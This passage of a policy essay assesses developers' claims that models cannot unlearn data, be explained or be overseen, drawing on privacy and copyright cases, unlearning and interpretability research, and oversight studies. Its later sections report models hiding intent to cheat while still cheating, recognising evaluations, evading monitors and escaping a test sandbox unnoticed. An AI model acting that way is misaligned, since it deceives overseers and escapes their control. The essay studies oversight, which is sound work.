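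A company in this position should at least ask the supplier for help, and should do so before signing the contract, while the supplier still has a reason to answer. Sears lost partly because it never contacted the manufacturer of the pajamas, and a bank that has not contacted its model's developer has no better basis for saying that it can't get the information.

A buyer that acquires a whole company, however, should answer for the design choices behind its model, because it gets both the model and the profits from that design. Otherwise a developer could remove the fault from a badly designed model by selling it to a new owner. The buyer can inspect the design records before the sale and pay less if they reveal a problem. If the seller hid the records, the buyer doesn't have that protection, so the regulator should pursue the seller where it still can and give the buyer a reasonable time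 to fix the system.

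## Judging a claim that a model cannot unlearn

In March 2023 Łukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, asked OpenAI to correct a short biography of him by ChatGPT that gave the wrong title and date for one of his articles. Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, quotes OpenAI's answer that it was "unable to change the information in the statement you have flagged". The company explained that ChatGPT predicts the most likely next word, which is not always the accurate one. It offered to stop ChatGPT from producing Olejnik's name at all.

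In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about a similar refusal. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong birth date for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about Schrems too.

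In a third, much worse case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and read that he had murdered two of his children. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In its second complaint, *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

Unlearning would have done little for Olejnik, Schrems and Holmen. Presumably no document in the training data called Holmen a murderer, so there was no document to remove. Models often produce false claims about people because the training data contains too little about them, and removing data could make that worse. All three needed ChatGPT to give the right answer or indicate that it had none. OpenAI later made ChatGPT search the web when users ask about a person, and noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT then stopped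 calling Holmen a murderer. So OpenAI may have been right that it could not correct a fact in the weights, but it could change what users read. noyb objects that the false information may still be inside the model, and that the law applies there too.

The regulators have been slow. Poland opened an investigation into Olejnik's complaint in September 2023 (Reuters, *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*, 2023). An undated MLex report, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, said a ruling was close. But Skowron wrote in *RODO zabija rozwój AI?* (July 2026) that the Polish regulator had been failing to cope with algorithms' errors for three years. This general criticism is only weak evidence that Olejnik's case is still open. The Irish regulator took over Holmen's complaint in 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in early 2026.

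### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, for example because a company processed it unlawfully. Neither right has an exception for cost or technical difficulty.

Other parts of the GDPR do allow for effort and cost. Under Article 5, a company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Under Article 19, a company must tell everyone who received the data about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Lawmakers therefore knew how to write an impossibility exception, but they left it out of the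 two rights that matter most here. A developer can still argue that a particular remedy is disproportionate, but only under general principles of EU law.

Some regulators doubted that these rights apply to models at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can ask for changes to its outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view that December, saying in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

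According to the opinion, a regulator can fine a company that developed a model unlawfully, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the training data. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A developer that proves it cannot remove one person's data may therefore strengthen the case for a harsher remedy.

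American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used faces from its users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and every facial recognition model it had developed with users' photos. Nobody had to establish whether the models could unlearn a face. Few people depended on Everalbum's models, but deleting a leading language model would disrupt the work of millions who had done nothing wrong.

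### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT, with web search turned off, simple questions such as what a song's lyrics were, and received recognizable but partly altered versions. OpenAI said its models stored no lyrics and only reflected patterns learned from all their training data. It also said it could not completely prevent such outputs, because nobody can reverse training or, at the current state of research, make a model unlearn specific content.

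The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that researchers have no complete solution for stopping models from reciting training data. The court still issued two bans, one on copies of the lyrics inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o and another on copies in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost up to €250,000.

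The court refused OpenAI's request for at least six months to comply. It also refused to let OpenAI pay compensation instead of stopping, which German copyright law allows only for infringers who were not at fault. The judges held that OpenAI had been at least negligent and had known since at least 2021 that its models memorized text.

OpenAI weakened its own defense when it argued about how much GEMA should deposit before enforcing the judgment. It wanted a sum large enough to cover about 18 months of lost profit, in case it had to withdraw the models and then won its appeal. But it had also said that training a new model takes six months. The court replied that it could reasonably expect OpenAI to train one, so at most six months of losses counted. A year had passed between GEMA's warning letter and the judgment, twice the time OpenAI said it needed to train a new model.

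The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. Other courts may also disagree about what a model contains. A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the Munich judgment as allowing developers to train on protected works under the EU's data mining exception, as long as the model does not memorize them. On that reading, OpenAI's mistake was letting its models memorize the lyrics, and it could have done more to prevent this before training than after.

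### Retraining and shards

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, compare an unlearned model with one trained without the unwanted data. Training involves chance, so unlearning and retraining can each produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining without the data would. It is approximate if the probabilities are only close, as measured by two numbers, ε and δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, a result with a 10 percent chance after retraining must have about a 9 to 11 percent chance after unlearning.

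Retraining from scratch unlearns data exactly, provided the developer first finds and deletes every copy, which requires good records of the training data.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) describe a cheaper exact method, called SISA, in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer has to choose it before training:

1. Divide the data at random into *S* parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each.
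2. Within each shard, add the data in *R* slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete a document, go back to the copy saved before its slice and retrain only that shard's model from there.

On average, deleting one document costs this share of a full retraining:

(1/*S*) × (2/3 + 1/(3*R*)).

With 20 shards of 10 slices each, the share to retrain is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5 percent. The invented company would pay €2.1 million to remove the book, instead of €60 million. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Fifty documents chosen at random will fall into about 18 of the 20 shards, so the company would have to retrain nearly everything.

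Bourtoule and colleagues measured more modest gains, partly because they tested many deletions at once. Their method was 4.6 times as fast as retraining on a simple set of shopping records, but only 1.4 times as fast on a large collection of images. The method is poorly suited to language models. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes it weaker, and running 20 models for every answer takes a lot of computation. Popular lyrics also appear on so many websites that copies would be in every shard.

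### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the weights of a finished model. One method reverses the usual training step, so the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. Another scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text on an unwanted topic and keeps them unchanged for other text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the second method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 64 to 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only one point.

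A low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a better check in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others. When the facts are independent, a model can answer only if the others were still in its weights. The models recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that they could undo the best unlearning methods with only 16 steps of further training.

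Hidden knowledge can return when someone trains the model further, sometimes even on harmless text, or compresses its weights to cut running costs. Outsiders can do this to a model they have downloaded, but usually not to one that runs only on the developer's computers, unless the developer sells further training as a service. Shallow unlearning may therefore be good enough for a hosted chatbot but nearly useless for a model with public weights.

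*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more durable method. The researchers first made a model suppress the unwanted knowledge, then partly scrambled a copy of it and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model's answers. The copy learned to answer like the first model without picking up the knowledge that model was suppressing. In tests on small models with language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 percent as much computing power to produce. For the company with the book, that would mean spending €36 million to €48 million instead of €60 million, which is a real saving but no longer a cheap fix.

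Unlearning also has side effects. Marino and colleagues describe a trade-off between forgetting thoroughly, preserving the model's abilities and keeping costs down. A model that forgets a document too thoroughly can reveal that the document was in its training data, because its answers about it become suspiciously bad. Removing some people's data can expose other people's data. Dishonest people could send fake deletion requests to run up a developer's costs.

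### Blocking outputs

An output filter blocks unwanted answers from a model. It is inexpensive and works within hours, but it removes nothing from the weights, so Marino and colleagues do not count it as unlearning. Testers check a filter by asking for the blocked material in many different ways and counting how often it gets through. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) showed that a filter for exact copies misses text with small changes. ChatGPT's altered lyrics would have passed such a filter.

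In the Munich case, even a perfect filter would have satisfied only the ban on outputs. But when a hosted chatbot defames someone, a filter can prevent most of the harm. It can also be more precise than OpenAI suggested to Schrems. A second model could check each answer for a claim about his birth date and leave the rest alone, though it can't be expected to work every time. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes OpenAI's form for requesting the removal of personal data as a way to limit the damage without solving the problem.

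### Filtering data before training

A model cannot recite a text that was not in its training data. The best evidence that developers can leave out a whole topic comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They wanted to build a model with public weights and little knowledge of biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained terms from a list, then used a second program to select which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training.

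O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the removed topic, but just as well on unrelated tests. The researchers also tried to teach the knowledge back, with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

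A developer could fairly point out that the experiment has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool found it, so filtering is less effective for an AI agent with web access. The models were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. Some dangerous abilities are harder than others to separate from useful ones. For example, a model that writes excellent software will know a good deal about breaking it, whatever its developer filters out.

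Anthropic also tested filtering, and reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025) that it cut a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33 percent, measured relative to guessing, without significantly hurting its other abilities. This is far from complete removal, and a developer that promises "removal" based on a filter should say how much of the knowledge remains.

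For books and lyrics, a simpler option is to remove repeated passages from the training data, since models memorize text mostly because they see it many times. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that this made models produce memorized text about ten times less often and also shortened training. GEMA argued in Munich that OpenAI could train a model on effectively deduplicated data or pay for licenses.

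### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also train on risky or disputed data but control which of the model's weights store what it learns from that data. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025), researchers trained small models on English Wikipedia and let the biology articles change only a reserved group of weights. Setting those weights to zero after training removed much of the models' biology knowledge and kept most of their other knowledge.

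This method has an advantage over filtering, which fails when the filter misses a document. Some biology text was not labeled, but once the reserved weights began to specialize in biology, they tended to absorb that text too. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with the scrambling method that Li and colleagues tested. The result may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

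FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released in July 2025, works at a larger scale, with up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model, and the developer combines the modules afterward. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's module without retraining. The other modules were never trained on the owner's data, so the removal is exact unless the public model was trained on copies of it. FlexOlmo is a counterexample to the companies' statement that nobody can remove data from a trained model. But it removes whole collections, such as a publisher's archive, and cannot remove one person's name that came from the public web.

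| Technique | What it removes | How to check it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All influence of the deleted data | Search the data for leftover copies | Any time, at full cost |
| Shards | The same, at lower cost for a few requests | The same search, plus training logs | Before training |
| Approximate unlearning | Mostly the ability to show the knowledge | Try to bring it back with further training | After training |
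| Output filter | Nothing from the weights | Ask in many different ways | Any time |
| Filtering the data | Most knowledge of a topic | Test the model, then try to teach it the topic | Before training |
| Removable parts | What the model stored in those parts | Take them out, then try to bring the knowledge back | Before training |

### Which version of the claim is true

Developers can truthfully say that nobody knows how to remove all influence of chosen data from a finished, conventionally trained large model both exactly and with little compute. A regulator should accept this as a claim about the state of the art on a given date. But retraining does work, and developers can do something about a harmful answer, so a claim that denies either is false. It is less clear whether a developer can durably remove a dangerous topic from a finished model. The 2025 results suggest that it can, using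 close to the compute needed for retraining, but they come from small models.

Which version matters depends on the right that someone relies on. Olejnik wanted a true statement about his article, so the difficulty of exact removal did not justify refusing him. GEMA won a ban on copies inside the model, so the central question there is whether they can be removed, and OpenAI's six-month estimate indicates that they can. A person who wants their address erased falls between these two cases. If a developer can show that nobody can extract the address from the weights, it has a good argument under the European Data Protection Board's test that the model no longer contains personal data, even if some trace of the document remains.

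A developer that claims a model cannot unlearn something should report the model's score on a quiz and also how well its best attempt at removal worked when an outside tester tried to bring the knowledge back. It should have tried more than one kind of method, and it should say when it will next train a model from scratch. If it does so every six months and requests arrive evenly, people would wait three months on average for the next training run to begin. That wait is tolerable for a request to remove a song but slow for a request to remove a false accusation of murder.

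Earlier data choices caused much of the difficulty. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the right to erasure had applied for almost five years, and researchers had described deduplication two years earlier. The Munich court found that the company had known about memorization since at least 2021. As noyb's lawyer pointed out, OpenAI could also have kept a searchable record of its training data. Without one, a developer cannot find what it is supposed to remove. These choices count against the developer under the test for self-made difficulties.

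By 2023, nobody had shown that training on separate shards of data could produce a competitive language model, and the methods for confining knowledge to removable parts came later. A regulator that blamed the developer of a 2023 model for not using these methods would be judging in hindsight. The excuse that no proven method was available is weaker for a new model, and it does not cover putting back data that someone has already asked the developer to remove.

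## Judging a claim that a model cannot be explained or overseen

Someone a chatbot has called a murderer wants the model changed, while a rejected loan applicant usually wants an explanation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an application to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, considered whether this requirement still applies when a lender's model is too complex for anyone to accurately identify the reasons.

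The CFPB decided in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex models. A lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defense. A lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, but it can comply by choosing a model whose reasons it can identify.

The duty is narrower than explaining the model. The lender must name the factors it actually considered and may not leave out a principal one. It cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score, or tick the closest reason on a sample form. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender can say so without showing why people with old cars miss more payments.

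Some lenders use a second program to estimate which factors affected a complex model's output. The CFPB warned that lenders must be able to check those estimates, and that this may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret. Rao's theorems support the warning, because a much simpler copy of a model must be wrong somewhere.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circular was one of 67 documents withdrawn that day during a review, and the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the Act, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A lender that argues its model is too opaque to explain no longer faces official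 guidance against that argument, but it still has to show that the Act allows an exception for opaque models, which the Act does not mention.

### What a rejected customer can learn in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar right in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian court had already found that the company broke the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by failing to explain adequately why it was unable to do so.

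The judges held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can see which personal data it used and how. It does not have to disclose its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A complicated formula would not be enough, because few customers could understand it. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

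The court also suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can often do this even if nobody understands the model. Suppose a scoring system uses ten facts about a customer, and each has one realistic alternative value. Changing one fact at a time takes 10 runs, and changing two at a time takes another 45. After these 55 runs, the company knows every change of one or two facts that would have reversed the decision.

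This works less well when a language model reads a free-text application, because there are endless ways to reword the application and a trivial change may alter the answer. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help either, since it can give a plausible reason that had no influence on the decision. A bank may truthfully say that it can't explain such rejections, but it created the difficulty itself if it could have used an ordinary scoring model.

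### Three meanings of "explain"

Developers and critics use "explaining the model" to mean several different tasks, and a developer may be able to do one but not another. A rejected customer wants the reasons for one decision. A hospital about to buy a diagnostic system needs to know how it generally behaves, such as which patients it tends to misjudge. A government worried about losing control of AI may want a developer to examine a model's internal workings and certify that it has no dangerous aims.

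A developer can explain a system's general behavior by testing it on thousands of cases and reporting where it fails. The hospital does not need to know what happens inside the model if the tests cover patients like its own. Tests are weaker evidence about aims, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well only during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A certificate would therefore need evidence from inside the model, and researchers have recently become much better at collecting it.

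### What researchers can read inside a model

Much of a language model consists of neurons, small units that combine signals from earlier in the model and become active in response. For years most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts so thoroughly that studying them one at a time was hopeless. In 2023 an Anthropic team rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

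In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalled both results and argued that the field had been too pessimistic. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive activity and its negative activity. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise.

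Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more formally on another open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron studied does. A second model, given a description, predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling two similar passages apart. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the descriptions. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

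Anthropic published supporting evidence two weeks later in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

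#### The critics' test

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group called inneratom-ai challenged Goodfire's optimism by measuring how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai counted the neurons that 23 open models of different sizes needed to stay within the same increase. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000.

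These counts give an idea of how much work a full explanation would take. As a rough illustration, if 3 percent of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were unexplained, that would include about 8,600 of those it needs for a single token. The counts do not refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, which the group plans to test separately.

Even a complete list of neuron descriptions would not explain how the neurons work together. For example, a model could have separate, well-understood neurons for money, secrecy and computer passwords, and combine them into a plan that no single description reveals. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

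*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows how well these methods work on those companies' private models. This is a reason for caution, but it does not excuse the companies, which can try the published methods on their own models.

### Which explanations are feasible

| What the duty demands | What a developer can do now | How to treat a claim that it is infeasible |
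|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | Rerun the system with changed facts, or use a simpler model | Usually reject it for loans and similar decisions, but consider it for free text |
| An account of general behavior | Test many realistic cases and study the neurons involved in failures | Reject it unless the duty demands a complete account |
| A certificate that the model has no dangerous aims | Look for warning signs, without being able to rule out others | Accept it as a claim about the state of the art on that date |

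The developer's best argument is that it can't certify that a large model lacks dangerous aims, because no published method can establish this. But even partial interpretability is useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in a model. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than programs trained for that purpose. A developer that can't certify its model could still be required to run such an audit.

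Results from 2023 are now poor evidence that neurons are unreadable. The old and new percentages come from different models and methods, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of progress. Still, a developer should repeat the work with current tools before making the claim.

Some developers may point out that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has full understanding of neural networks as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes the change largely to urgent safety work, such as investigating what models were "thinking" when they misbehaved. Nobody had discovered that full understanding was impossible, so the change is better evidence about how long the work may take than about whether it can be done.

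A model's design also affects how much of it researchers can interpret. Cammarata studied InceptionV1, an older image model with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary changes to its architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. The engineers who introduced these changes wanted better performance and made models easier to interpret by accident. The result may not carry over to language models, but a developer that blames its architecture for making a model hard to interpret should say which alternatives it compared.

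### The duty of human oversight

Overseers often have less time than researchers, because they may have to understand what a system is doing before it causes harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it.

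The article mentions technical feasibility only once. A developer must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both. If engineers cannot build an automatic warning into a hiring system, the developer can instead specify that a recruiter reviews every rejection. To avoid the duty altogether, a developer would have to show that no combination of these measures is effective, and such a system should not be on the market.

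A person who nominally reviews decisions may catch few errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

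Results from other fields are also discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People improved the result in tasks where they were better than the AI. So people overseeing a system that outperforms them may make its decisions worse on average, even if they occasionally prevent a disaster.

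These studies are evidence that one common form of human oversight, in which a person sees the machine's answer first and then approves it, does not work. A developer could also cite them to argue that effective oversight is infeasible, but they support that claim less well. Lawmakers anticipated part of the problem in Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust machines too much, but awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. An organization could also have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, and regularly insert known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. A developer that claims people cannot oversee its system should have results from such tests.

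#### When there is too much to read

The volume of actions also makes AI agents hard to oversee. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one employee can review 200. If the employee picks actions at random and recognizes 80 percent of the harmful ones they review, the chance of catching any particular harmful action is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 percent.

Suppose that another AI model screens the actions first. It flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 100 a day. The employee can read every flagged action, so the chance of catching a harmful one rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a developer who correctly says that nobody can read every action could still be wrong to conclude that nobody can oversee the system. The result depends on how well the screening model can tell harmful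 actions from harmless ones.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text gives overseers a rare chance to notice an intention to misbehave. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as scratch paper, so it can't easily leave out a complicated plan. On easier tasks, it may not need the text but often writes down its intentions anyway.

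In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the cheating model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

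Korbak and colleagues describe several other ways a sensible-looking training choice can destroy a safeguard. If developers reward only correct final answers for long enough, the model's reasoning may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Training a model to write agreeable answers can also make its reasoning more agreeable and less honest. Some new designs would let models reason in strings of numbers instead of words, so people would have no written reasoning to check.

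Developers can avoid some of this damage. They can hide the reasoning from the programs that grade a model, measure how readable it is throughout training, and go back to an earlier version if it gets worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, suggests that developers might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. But it also acknowledges that checking a model's reasoning step by step during training may make the model safer, even though its reasoning then becomes less reliable evidence.

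#### How quickly the safeguard is weakening

AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that overseers depend on are weakening. Its researchers tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. A model that can solve such problems without written working has less need to write its reasoning down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular thoughts when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

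In another test, AISI told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor could see only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 made an attempt in the least protected sandbox, it got out unnoticed 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The results suggest that monitors can't rely on actions alone, though the test didn't measure how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

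*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, found that some of these properties were weakening faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful. Its results support a claim that overseers cannot catch everything by reading a model's reasoning, but they don't give a developer grounds to stop trying to keep that reasoning readable.

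#### Who made the reasoning unreadable

Suppose a developer tells a regulator in 2027 that nobody can oversee its new model because the model's reasoning no longer makes sense. The regulator can apply the test for self-created difficulties. The problem was foreseeable from July 2025 at the latest, when Korbak and colleagues published their warning. Korbak's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so those companies can hardly say they had not heard of it. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and again urged developers to preserve the means of oversight when they design their systems.

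It is harder to decide whether the developer had a workable alternative. If the developer graded the reasoning directly, it could have stopped, and the regulator should ask what it would have given up by stopping. If a larger model needs to write less, the only way to avoid the problem may have been to build a less capable model. The developer's training records should show which happened, and a comparison between versions trained with and without grading of the reasoning would be better evidence than either side's opinion.

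Companies have already made questionable choices of this kind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes one section as being about exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, since a regulator could not otherwise take it into account. The exposure should still count against Anthropic if the company later says that those models' reasoning is too unreliable to use.

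A developer also has to show that it tried other ways to oversee the model, such as monitoring its internal signals while it works. Lindsey says that the decline in readable reasoning makes such methods more urgent. They are less mature than reading the model's reasoning, so a developer may reasonably say that they cannot replace it yet, but it still has to test them.

### When outsiders judge the evidence

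Developers rarely tell officials that they can't oversee their models. They are more likely to admit that their methods are imperfect and argue that the remaining risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this argument at length. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behavior in most situations. It also lists reasons it could be wrong. For example, its models may be better at acting covertly, or may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

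METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

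Their agreement therefore weakly supports the claim that Anthropic can oversee its models. An argument based on what a model cannot do gets weaker as models become more capable. If a developer asks to be excused from better oversight because the risk is low, the regulator should accept that only for the models the evidence covers, and should want a new assessment before the next release.

The review also had limits. Anthropic had found willing outside evaluators, which some developers have not managed to do, but it gave them only its internal report. It could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions at its request. Even with this limited access, they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

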